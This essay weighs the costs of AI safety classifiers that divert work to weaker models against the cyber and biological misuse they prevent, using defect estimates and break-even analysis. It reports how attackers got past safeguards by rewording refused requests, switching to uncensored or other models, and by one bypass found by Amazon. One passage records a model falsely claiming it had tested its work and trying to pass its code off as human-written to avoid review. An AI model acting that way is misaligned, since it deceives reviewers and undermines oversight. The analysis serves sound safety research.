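A bad patch becomes an escaped defect only if the people and tools checking it miss it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI reviewers catch bugs. The researchers collected bugs that people had found and fixed, traced each one to the change that introduced it, and asked AI agents to review that change without telling them it contained a bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of 1,000 open-source cases. In February, an agent using Opus 4.6 named it in 47.7%.

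Opus 5 did worse on bugs that had been harder for people to catch. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged, but only 64.2% of those that people found afterwards, so it missed 35.8% of the bugs that had got past human review. If human reviewers let through a share $h$ of bad patches and an AI reviewer misses 35.8% of those, $0.358h$ escape both reviews. For that share to be 5%, as in the example, $h$ must be about 14%. If people let through half of the bad patches, about 18% would escape both reviews, and the example would have 322 defects instead of 90.

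Tests would catch some of these, but several other findings suggest a higher escape rate. The AI reviewers did much worse on a company's private code, and they had more trouble with large changes, bugs that depend on distant parts of a program, and changes meant to fix another bug. A diverted security repair could involve all of these. The collection also contains only bugs that somebody eventually found. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grows with the length and complexity of the task, so the switch may do the most harm on the changes that reviewers check least well.

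Human reviewers may be paying less attention too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes made without AI. About 80% of the changes made without AI still got at least one human review. The drop in comments could mean less care, but it could also mean cleaner code or longer changes.

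Passing tests are weak evidence that code is correct when the same model wrote both the code and the tests. *Vibe Coding* cites evidence that AI-written tests can compile and pass yet catch fewer faults than tests written by people. Lu and colleagues check for this by running the model's new tests on the old, broken program, where the tests should fail. Any team could do the same after switching to a weaker model.

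### How many faults survive

Faults in AI-written code do reach published software. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automated checkers on public code before and after 302,579 AI-written commits (saved changes). The commits introduced 484,366 problems, and 22.7% of those the team could track were still in the latest version. But 89.3% of the problems were untidy code that still worked. The 28,931 errors that could make a program fail came from 1,650 commits, about 0.5% of the total.

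One such error was in Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages. The coding agent Devin had written a call that used an undefined variable, so the function crashed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer took 42 days to fix it. Crashes are among the easiest software failures to notice, but somebody still has to run the code and report the problem.

Other evidence suggests that AI-written code is no worse than code written by people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tracked merged changes for 90 days and found that projects reversed 11.5% of human changes, compared with a range across five AI agents from 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex to 14.5% for Devin. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged changes by agents with the same number by people. The agents' changes were about as likely or less likely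 to introduce bugs, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

Both results partly reflect the tasks people tend to give agents, which are repetitive and clearly defined. Kraishan's data end in July 2025, well before Fable 5, but they show that the choice of agent can matter more than whether the author is a person or a machine, which partly supports the critics. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) adds that quick approval is a poor guide to quality. Among the agents' merged bug fixes, real bugs were less common than other problems but disproportionately severe.

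These studies show that reviewers let faults through, but they don't measure how many more get through after a switch, because none compares diverted tasks with similar tasks that stayed on the stronger model.

### Varying the 90

The table changes one number at a time and leaves the other two at 1%, 18 points and 5%.

| Change to the example | Extra escaped defects per million tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
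| 5% of tasks diverted, the ceiling Anthropic gave in June for sessions | 450 |
| 20.9% diverted, as on Terminal-Bench in June | about 1,880 |
| No extra failures on diverted tasks | 0 |
| 39 points more failures, the top of the range for Terminal-Bench | 195 |
| 1% of failures unnoticed | 18 |
| 28.1% unnoticed, the share of bugs that the best AI reviewer missed | about 506 |

Combining the 20.9% with the 28.1% gives about 10,600. A team would get near that figure only if it did mostly command-line work and let an AI reviewer approve everything. The result is zero if the weaker model does the diverted tasks just as well, as Opus 4.8 did in Tessl's tests.

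A single measurement can also replace the first two steps, since $d\times\Delta$ is the overall fall in the success rate. The safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro by 0.3 points, which would give 150 escaped defects per million tasks if the difference was not due to chance. On the September version of Terminal-Bench, Fable 5.1 was 5.1 points behind Mythos 5.1, which gives 2,550 per million. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) points out that Anthropic attributes that gap to its cybersecurity safeguards. paddo also describes the tasks as having nothing to do with cybersecurity.

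The share of failures that go unnoticed is the least certain of the three numbers, and the one an engineering team can do most to change. An AI developer can measure how often its classifiers divert a task, but it usually can't see what happens to the code afterwards.

### Would anyone trace an outage to a weaker model?

AI-assisted changes have already caused outages. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's retail business called engineers to a meeting about a series of incidents, some involving "Gen-AI assisted changes". In December 2025, Amazon's coding tool Kiro deleted the environment it was working in to rebuild it, which interrupted a customer cost calculator for 13 hours. Orosz blames the broad permissions engineers had given the tool and doesn't mention any model weakened for safety.

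Nobody has shown a link between the outages of November 2026 and a degraded model, so they don't support the critics' argument either. The outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others, within a week. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. That case also shows that fixing faults quickly carries its own risk, so delaying a repair is not always harmful on balance.

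The lack of a documented case is weak evidence against a small effect and somewhat stronger evidence against a large one. Suppose that the stronger model fails on 12% of all tasks, as Mythos 5 did on Terminal-Bench, and that 5% of those failures go unnoticed. A million tasks then produce 6,000 escaped defects without any fallback, and the 90 that the fallback adds in the example raise the total by 1.5%. If outages came from these defects at random, investigators would have to examine about 47 outages to have an even chance of finding one that the fallback caused. If the fallback added 1,880 defects instead, it would account for nearly a quarter of the total, and five outages would probably include one.

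It is even weaker evidence if investigators can't recognise a case. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in June even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model was answering. A program's version history may show that Claude wrote a change, but it often doesn't show which version of Claude. Liu and colleagues grouped all versions under one name. Investigators would also have to show that the stronger model would have avoided the fault, perhaps by giving it the same task several times. Few companies are likely to do this while trying to restore a service.

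### What a warned engineer can do

The developers have a good reply to much of this criticism. An engineer who sees a notice that the model has switched can stop, check the work more carefully, or use another tool. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can also apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

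Extra checking could even leave the code with fewer defects than if the stronger model had done the work. Suppose the stronger model would have failed on 12% of the 10,000 diverted tasks, or 1,200, and 5% of those failures would have gone unnoticed, leaving 60 escaped defects. The weaker model fails on 30%, or 3,000, so 150 defects escape if engineers still miss 5% of failures. The difference is the original 90. If the notice leads engineers to check carefully enough that they miss only 2%, 60 defects escape and the fallback adds none. If they miss less than 2%, the fallback reduces the total.

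Stronger models need checking too. Anthropic recorded that Mythos 5 reported a release as healthy without sufficient verification, said it had tested work from end to end when it had not, and tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. Engineers who trust a strong model may miss failures like these, and a notice that makes them suspicious of the weaker model has some value.

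But extra checking has limits. The weaker model may be easier to attack. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the September models happened on the fallback model. The notice helps only if it reaches the person who approves the code, which may not happen when an agent works overnight. If only half of the diverted tasks get the extra checking, 105 defects escape, 45 more than with the stronger model.

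## How much misuse a degraded model prevents

Developers accept some harm to honest engineers because they expect to prevent worse harm by attackers. How much they prevent depends on what attackers do after a refusal. If an attacker gets the same help from another model an hour later, the refusal has only delayed the attack by an hour. Prevented misuse is therefore the harm attackers would have done with the full model, minus the harm they still do with the degraded model or their next best tool. On the evidence from 2026, the amount prevented is probably large for difficult exploits, small for everyday hacking and very uncertain for biological weapons.

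Anthropic used a similar standard when it launched Fable 5, describing uplift as help towards serious harm that an attacker couldn't have got elsewhere. Its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), instead compares the harm done with AI to the harm done without it. That comparison fairly measures what AI adds to crime, but it overstates what a safeguard on one model prevents, because attackers can still use other models.

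### From blocked requests to prevented attacks

Blocked requests are easy to count, but they can far outnumber the attacks prevented. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 requests in a month, 900 from legitimate users and one each from 100 attackers. With the full model, 50 of the attackers would have succeeded. After the block, 20 attackers give up and 80 switch to another model, with which 40% of them, or 32, succeed. The classifier has therefore prevented 18 attacks.

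In general, if the classifier blocks $A$ attackers and a share $g$ of them give up, the number of attacks prevented is

$$P=A\,\bigl[s_F-(1-g)\,s_N\bigr],$$

where $s_F$ is the success rate with the full model and $s_N$ is the rate with the next best tool. That tool may be the same model, if the attacker finds a way around the safeguard.

The count misleads in other ways too. An attacker who rewords one request ten times adds ten blocks, although there is only one attack to prevent. The count also leaves out any attackers who hear about the safeguards and never try. A stronger model might also make each attack more damaging, which neither the count nor $P$ includes.

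Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get Claude models to do short hacking tasks and could start again whenever a model blocked it. According to the June system card, this attacker completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7. An attacker who switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.7 would have completed 73 of every 100 tasks, so Fable 5's safeguards prevented at most 27, even though they seem to have stopped 95. Older models could usually do these tasks, so this result applies only to easy attacks.

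The safeguards also held up well against human attackers. In a public competition, testers made about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 and succeeded on only two tasks, both fairly simple. The UK AI Security Institute got further with Fable 5 itself, obtaining answers to single harmful questions within hours. After about two more days, it sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack.

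### Difficult exploits

Degrading the strongest model prevents the most misuse when that model can do something attackers' other tools can't. In Anthropic's Firefox 147 test, for example, Mythos 5 built a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 often gained some control over the program but seldom ran its own code.

If 100 attackers had to switch from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 for this work, and none gave up, about 80 fewer would succeed. On CyberGym, where a model only has to reproduce a known vulnerability from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%, so about 6 fewer would succeed. How much misuse the safeguard prevents therefore depends heavily on the task.

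Finding new faults falls somewhere between the two. In the June card, Mythos 5 found a fault at 80.0% of OSS-Fuzz entry points and Opus 4.8 at 61.5%, but Anthropic's July comparison gives 38.5% for Opus 4.8. The two Opus 4.8 figures add up to exactly 100%, so one of them may be the share of entry points where it found no fault. If the June figure is right, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by about 18 points, not 41.

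The Firefox test was easier than a real attack. The models started with known crashes, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits what an attacker can do after taking over a web page. Mozilla had also fixed the vulnerabilities in the next version. In the UK institute's June tests, Mythos 5 took over a simulated company network with weak security in 6 of 10 attempts, but no model had completed a version with some basic defences.

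Outside reviewers agree the jump in ability was real. The UK AISI's April assessment, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, calls the model a step up from earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of writing exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

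Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also put up to $100 million of credits into the search, and older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with the same funding. The review suggests that the model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which vulnerabilities were serious. Those advantages help both attackers and defenders, though a defender with thousands of reports to check may gain more from them.

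### The Amazon report

The bypass that Amazon's researchers found in June shows how little a block can prevent. Fable 5 found vulnerabilities that weaker models could also find, and in one case it wrote code demonstrating an exploit. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on a Thursday night to share its findings, and the government imposed export controls the next day.

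Anthropic then tested other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. For this exploit, $s_F$ and $s_N$ were therefore about equal. Blocking the bypass would prevent an attack only if the attacker gave up instead of trying another model, yet the classifier Anthropic added afterwards interrupted a good deal of ordinary debugging.

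Anthropic has since proposed four criteria for judging how serious a bypass is. The first, "capability gain", is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond widely available tools, including weaker models. Amazon's bypass would score low on this. The other three are how many kinds of attack the bypass works for, how much effort an attack then takes, and how easily other people could find the technique.

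Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, since its models were off the market at the time. It also didn't explain how much information it gave the weaker models, and hints about where to look would make the task easier. The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers found, so someone using the same technique for longer might have got more out of Fable 5.

### What attackers used in 2026

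The attackers in Anthropic's September report used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no cyberattack that used Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026. The only misuse of those two models in the report was a case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on their answers.

Yet the attackers did serious damage. One espionage group, which Anthropic links to Russia, targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI rebuild its tools whenever security products detected them. A criminal group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Fable 5's safeguards could not have prevented any of this, because the attackers used other models.

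Anthropic's cases are not enough to show that the safeguards on Fable 5 worked perfectly. The public could use the model for only about 65 days of those nine months, roughly a quarter of the time, and investigators may not yet have found every case. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers a larger sample of 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds used Claude to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, and 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Anthropic found these accounts through automated safeguards and its investigators, so the sample leaves out anyone who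 avoided both.

Logs that attackers left behind give a better idea of how often a refusal stops them. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) recounts how the owner of a hacked server found AI agents that the attacker had copied onto it and gave the files to researchers at OALABS. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that in more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the attacker reworded the request and carried on, so the ten flags apparently prevented nothing.

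*Keep going bro you've got this*, by security researchers at Cisco Talos, covers a wider collection of logs and reaches much the same conclusion, that safeguards gave little protection and most attackers got around them without any sophisticated method. One attacker left a model that kept refusing for an uncensored one, which did the work. Another model started to refuse only after it had built the basic attack tool. Some refusals seem to have held, as when models demanded proof that a user had permission to test a company's systems.

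Logs like these come from careless attackers. Most of the models in the Talos logs were closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). But Talos collected records left by programs such as Claude Code and Codex, so it would have found fewer people who ran an open-weight model on their own machines. The OALABS attacker used models from late 2025, and even Opus 4.6, released after them, had no classifiers that blocked cyberattacks. His success shows that the older safeguards were weak, but it is little evidence of how well Fable 5's work.

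The sources disagree about who gains most from AI. Talos found that skilled attackers gained far more than novices, who could build tools but struggled to do much with them. Anthropic says that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. The OALABS case supports this, because a man who gave vague instructions and left his own CV on the server broke into at least 14 companies. Skilled attackers are probably also better at switching tools. If so, safeguards mostly stop novices, who would have done less harm on average, though there may be many more of them.

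Some attackers use other people's accounts. Anthropic describes criminals using a stolen access key for about three weeks, and Talos saw signs of the same practice. This is a particular risk for tiered access, because a key stolen from an approved security team could give an attacker the less restricted model.

### The lag of open-weight models

A safeguard on a closed model stops preventing misuse once an open-weight model can do the same work, since users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Uren's example of how soon this can happen is Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026, about two months after Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2. An independent evaluation found it competitive with both on structured security tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

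The lag therefore depends on the task. There was none for the exploit in Amazon's report. It may be a couple of months for everyday hacking, and Uren thinks the OALABS attacker could have used an open-weight model instead by June. The lag is longer for difficult exploits, where the safeguards matter most. Overall, it is still some months in December 2026.

A few months can make a big difference because the models improve quickly. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the UK institute estimated in February that models' time horizon for cyber tasks, roughly the length of the tasks they can complete, was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved faster than that. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model two months behind can handle tasks about 74% as long ($2^{-2/4.7}$), and one seven months behind about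 36% as long.

Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on improving security. He may be right in the long run, but delaying bad actors can still be useful. If the classifier in the earlier example prevents 18 attacks a month for the six months before an open-weight model catches up, it prevents 108 attacks. Defenders can also use those months to fix faults. That benefit has been modest so far in open-source software, where maintainers had patched only 12% of the faults that Anthropic had reported by November.

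### Biological weapons

Cyberattacks are common enough for investigators to count some of them and see which models the attackers used. A biological attack could kill a great many people, but these attacks are too rare for comparable records to exist, so researchers have to test how much a model helps with individual steps and then judge what that would mean for a whole attack.

The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found that access to AI had little effect on novices' performance. It gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that stand in for making a virus. Half had only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models of summer 2025 with their safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared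 with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The classifiers were off, so the difference between the groups is an estimate of the most that classifiers could have prevented among such novices. A single developer's classifiers would prevent less, because the comparison group had no AI, whereas someone they blocked could use another company's model.

However, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

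AI seems to help novices more with work on a computer than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. A lack of practical skill may have held people back in the laboratory, where both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

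The laboratory trial mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which are now well over a year old. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell just short of replacing the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In August, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift" and that it outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

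One of Anthropic's main reasons was an exercise in which six teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, used Mythos 5 to design a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three with plant-disease specialists. Graders estimated that the plans, which took 16 hours, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. If the specialists' knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. The result therefore fits Anthropic's view that the model made up for missing expertise, but six teams are too few to establish it.

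But every team had Mythos 5 and none had Opus 4.8, the weaker fallback model, so the exercise doesn't show how much misuse the fallback prevents. On a virology test with images, Mythos 5 scored 56%, Opus 4.8 scored 47% and human experts scored 22%. Switching to Opus 4.8 removes 9 points of Mythos 5's 34-point lead over the experts, so on this test the fallback leaves most of the dangerous knowledge available. Opus 4.8's own classifiers against weapons requests may prevent more misuse than the switch does. The gap between the models could also be much wider in original research, which Fable 5's additional biology safeguards are mainly meant to restrict.

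Nobody has shown that Mythos 5's plans would work in a laboratory. In another Anthropic trial, five teams used the model to plan a biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic still thinks the model could speed up a well-resourced team of experts. Such a team may also have the best chance of getting around the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that a sophisticated state might well get the unguarded model if it tried hard, for instance by stealing its weights. It doesn't think states are currently prioritizing this.

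### Why a quiet year proves little

When catastrophes are rare, their absence after the release of a guarded model is almost no evidence that its safeguards work. Suppose that a model without safeguards would lead to a biological catastrophe in 2% of years. A year without one is then 98% likely if the safeguards do nothing and 100% likely if they are perfect. Someone who began the year thinking the safeguards were equally likely to be perfect or useless should end it 50.5% confident that they are perfect.

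Comparisons with GPT-5.5 don't show that Mythos Preview would be safe without safeguards. Epoch AI describes an argument that Mythos Preview can't be so dangerous because GPT-5.5 matched it on many tests and no disaster followed GPT-5.5's release. But some of those tests used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others were so easy that both models scored close to the maximum. Even if the two models were equal, a few months without a disaster would not be enough evidence, especially since OpenAI also restricts its models.

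Cyberattacks are frequent enough that their absence is stronger evidence. If investigators would have expected to find ten attacks by the end of August with Fable 5 unguarded, finding none with the safeguards in place would be very unlikely to be luck. But that wouldn't show how much harm the safeguards prevented, because the attackers might have settled for Opus, avoided detection, or carried out the same attacks with another company's model, where Anthropic couldn't see them.

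Developers could share records of banned accounts to see how many attackers reappeared on another service and whether they succeeded there. They could also compare attacks before and after a safeguard changes. On 1 September, Anthropic began allowing Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, which it had largely blocked in Fable 5. If investigators look equally hard for attacks before and after that date and find no increase in those that begin with a vulnerability search, the earlier block probably prevented little.

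## Weighing the two harms against each other

A safeguard is worth having if the misuse it prevents would have done more harm than the safeguard does to honest work. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this balance the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and warn that restricting a model can reduce legitimate use more than misuse. No developer has published enough figures to calculate the balance for a real model, but anyone can work out how much misuse a safeguard would have to prevent to be worthwhile and judge whether that amount is plausible.

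### The account

The net benefit of a safeguard is

$$V=M-c\,(D+R)-W.$$

Here $M$ is the harm from the misuse that degrading the model prevents, $D$ is the number of extra defects that escape into production, $R$ is the number of existing defects that stay unrepaired, $c$ is the average harm from one defect, and $W$ is the value of the working time lost. All the terms must be measured against the same baseline.

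Lost time is the easiest to measure, because a developer can count the switches to a weaker model and ask users how long each one delayed them. The developer can also test how often the weaker model fails where the stronger one would have succeeded, but only its customers can see how many of those failures reach production. Unrepaired defects are even harder to measure, because there is no record of a repair that nobody made. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which uses data from a real cyber-defence competition, found no earlier systematic study of how refusals affect legitimate defenders. For prevented misuse, investigators can count some cyberattacks, but any figure for biological attacks is mostly judgement.

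### A threshold for one request

A classifier has to deal with one request at a time. Let $p$ be the chance that a request is harmful, $H$ the extra harm if the stronger model helps with it, and $L$ the loss to a legitimate user who gets the weaker model instead. Answering with the stronger model does $pH$ of harm on average, and diverting the request does $(1-p)L$. The developer should therefore divert when

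$$pH>(1-p)L,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>p^*=\frac{L}{H+L}.$$

This is the comparison behind tiered access, solved for $p$.

Suppose a diversion costs an engineer $50, perhaps half an hour's work. If the stronger model's help would add $5 million of harm, the threshold is $50/5{,}000{,}050$, or about 1 in 100,000. If it would add $5,000, the threshold is $50/5{,}050$, or about 1 in 100.

A threshold of 1 in 100,000 justifies a very wide safety margin. If 100,000 engineers and 10 attackers send similar requests, $p$ is about 1 in 10,000. Diverting all of these requests costs the engineers $5 million. It prevents $50 million of harm if $H$ is $5 million, but only $50,000 if $H$ is $5,000. With the larger $H$, the developer is right to flag the requests even though 99.99% of them are harmless. Many false positives therefore do not by themselves show that a margin is too wide.

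No classifier can estimate such small chances reliably. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests of some kind are harmful, a developer would have to examine about 300,000 of them without finding a harmful one. In practice the developer has to guess, and a tenfold error in $H$ changes the threshold by about a factor of ten.

### Substitutes and bystanders

The rule gives bad answers if the developer counts all the harm an attacker could do with the stronger model. $H$ should include only the harm the attacker couldn't do with another tool. The table assumes that each success does $5 million of damage, that diverted attackers get Opus 4.8's help, that none of them gives up, and that $L$ is still $50.

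| Task | Success with Mythos 5 | Success with Opus 4.8 | $H$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Firefox 147 exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | $3.98 million | 1 in 80,000 |
| Reproducing a known vulnerability (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% | $285,000 | 1 in 5,700 |
| Producing the exploit in Amazon's report | Same | Same | $0 | Never divert |

A developer that ignored substitutes would set the CyberGym threshold about 15 times too low and flag a lot of harmless work for little protection. For the exploit in Amazon's report, diverting anyone would cause harm and bring no benefit.

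The opposite mistake is to count only the engineer's time in $L$. People who depend on the engineer's software are also harmed when a defect reaches production, and they have no say in which model wrote the code. In the earlier example, classifiers diverted 10,000 of a million tasks and 90 extra defects reached production, or 0.009 per diverted task. If the average defect does $100,000 of harm, that adds $900 per diverted task to the engineer's $50. The threshold for a $5 million attack rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 5,300.

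### Pricing the 90 defects

The next table does this for several prices. It adds $500,000 of lost work ($50 for each of the 10,000 diverted tasks) and assumes that every prevented attack would have caused $5 million in damage.

| Average harm per defect | Harm from 90 defects | Total with lost work | Attacks to prevent per million tasks | Threshold for one request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $90,000 | $590,000 | 0.12 | 1 in 85,000 |
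| $10,000 | $900,000 | $1.4 million | 0.28 | 1 in 36,000 |
| $100,000 | $9 million | $9.5 million | 1.9 | 1 in 5,300 |
| $1 million | $90 million | $90.5 million | 18.1 | 1 in 550 |

If a defect costs $1,000 on average, the safeguard must prevent one such attack in about every 8.5 million tasks to break even. At $1 million a defect, it must prevent 18 per million tasks. Nobody knows the true average. It could be high even if most defects are harmless. If one defect in 1,000 caused a $100 million outage and the rest did no harm, the average would be $100,000.

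The number of defects is as uncertain as the price of each one. If a notice makes engineers check the weaker model's work carefully enough to catch the extra failures, only the lost time remains, and preventing one attack per ten million tasks would offset it. In the worst combination from the earlier example, 10,600 defects escaped. At $100,000 each, the safeguard would have to prevent about 214 attacks per million tasks to break even. Refusals add a separate cost. In the example where engineers abandoned repairs, 50 faults remained, which would cost $5 million at the same price.

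Regulators reason this way when they know roughly what a rule will cost but not what it will achieve. Cass Sunstein, who used to run the White House office that reviews regulations, defends this method, which he calls break-even analysis, in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). Regulators work out how high the benefits would have to be to justify the rule. The US Transportation Security Administration used the method in November 2024 when it proposed cybersecurity rules for railways, pipelines and buses that would cost about $308 million a year. The agency argued that preventing a few significant incidents, or a single very damaging one, would be worth more than the rules cost.

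A break-even figure is useful only if someone can judge whether the benefits reach it. Sunstein suggests looking for upper or lower bounds, borrowing values from similar cases, or, if neither is possible, stating the conditions under which the rule would be worthwhile. All three can be tried on the 90 defects. A developer that could document two prevented attacks per million tasks, at $5 million each, would have a lower bound just high enough to cover the $9.5 million row. American agencies valued a statistical life at about $9 million when Sunstein was writing, so the same row breaks even if the safeguard saves about one life per million tasks. Failing both, the developer could state that the safeguard is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by at least 1 in 105,000.

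The last kind of argument is easy to abuse. Sunstein describes a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars. The government put its likely cost at $546–620 million and its measurable benefits at $265–396 million, then adopted it anyway, partly because of the anguish of parents who run over their own children. That may have been the right decision, but the government never stated how much the unmeasured benefits had to be worth. Anthropic likewise warns of catastrophic misuse in biology without stating how much preventing it would have to be worth. Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, quotes a warning that cost-benefit sums can mislead when important effects have no money value. In this case, nobody has put a figure on either the harm from misuse or the harm from defects.

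### Trading one risk for another

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener developed a general theory of such choices in their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*. They call the danger a measure is meant to reduce the target risk, and any danger it creates a countervailing risk. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, compares regulators with doctors, whose treatments also injure some patients. He argues that a regulator should maximise

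$$\Delta TR-\Delta CR,$$

the reduction in the target risk minus the increase in countervailing risks, after allowing for the cost of studying them. This rules out ignoring side effects. It also rules out "do no harm" as a strict rule, because a measure with some side effects may do far more good than one with none.

By 1997, driver-side airbags in American cars had saved about 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both types passed Wiener's test, but the passenger-side ones needed improvement much more. If they inflated less forcefully, they would kill fewer children but also save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag could kill fewer children and save more adults, which Wiener calls a "risk-superior" move.

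Developers have the same two options when they adjust a classifier. Raising the threshold for a flag is like the gentler airbag, because fewer engineers lose the stronger model but more attackers get it. The August biology update looks more like the smart airbag, because Anthropic cut fallbacks by about 85% while the classifier still generally caught dangerous requests. SC Media reported that Anthropic described Fable 5's safeguards at launch as "still stricter than would be ideal". The theory suggests considering how fast Anthropic could build a better classifier, as well as how strict the existing one should be.

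The best policy can also change even if the measure itself stays the same. England made smallpox vaccination compulsory in 1853 and voluntary again in 1948, by which time the vaccine was causing more cases of illness than the virus. A safeguard against difficult exploits could also come to do more harm than good once open-weight models can produce the same exploits, because it would prevent less misuse but still interrupt engineers until somebody loosened it.

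### Errors in drug approval

Drug regulators also have to weigh the risk of approving a drug that doesn't work (a Type I error) against the risk of rejecting one that does (a Type II error). Passing an attacker's request to the stronger model is like approving a useless drug, and diverting an engineer's request away from it is like rejecting a useful one. By convention, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of being approved after a trial, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) ask what that chance should be if the regulator wants to minimise total harm to patients.

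Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) give the details in a working paper with the same title. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the chances of a Type I and a Type II error, $c_1$ and $c_2$ the harm each does per patient, and $N$ the number of patients with the disease. If the drug is as likely to work as not, the expected harm is

$$\tfrac12 N\,(c_1\alpha+c_2\beta)+\text{harm during the trial}.$$

They then look for the trial size and approval threshold $\alpha$ that minimize the expected harm. They set $c_1$, the harm per patient of approving a useless drug, at 0.07, based on data on the side effects of medical treatment. They set $c_2$, the harm per patient of rejecting a drug that works, to the severity of the disease on a scale from 0 to 1. Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, so rejecting a drug that works does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one. The best $\alpha$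 is 27.9%, more than eleven times the standard. Prostate cancer has a severity of 0.05, partly because good treatments exist, and its best $\alpha$ is 1.2%. The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

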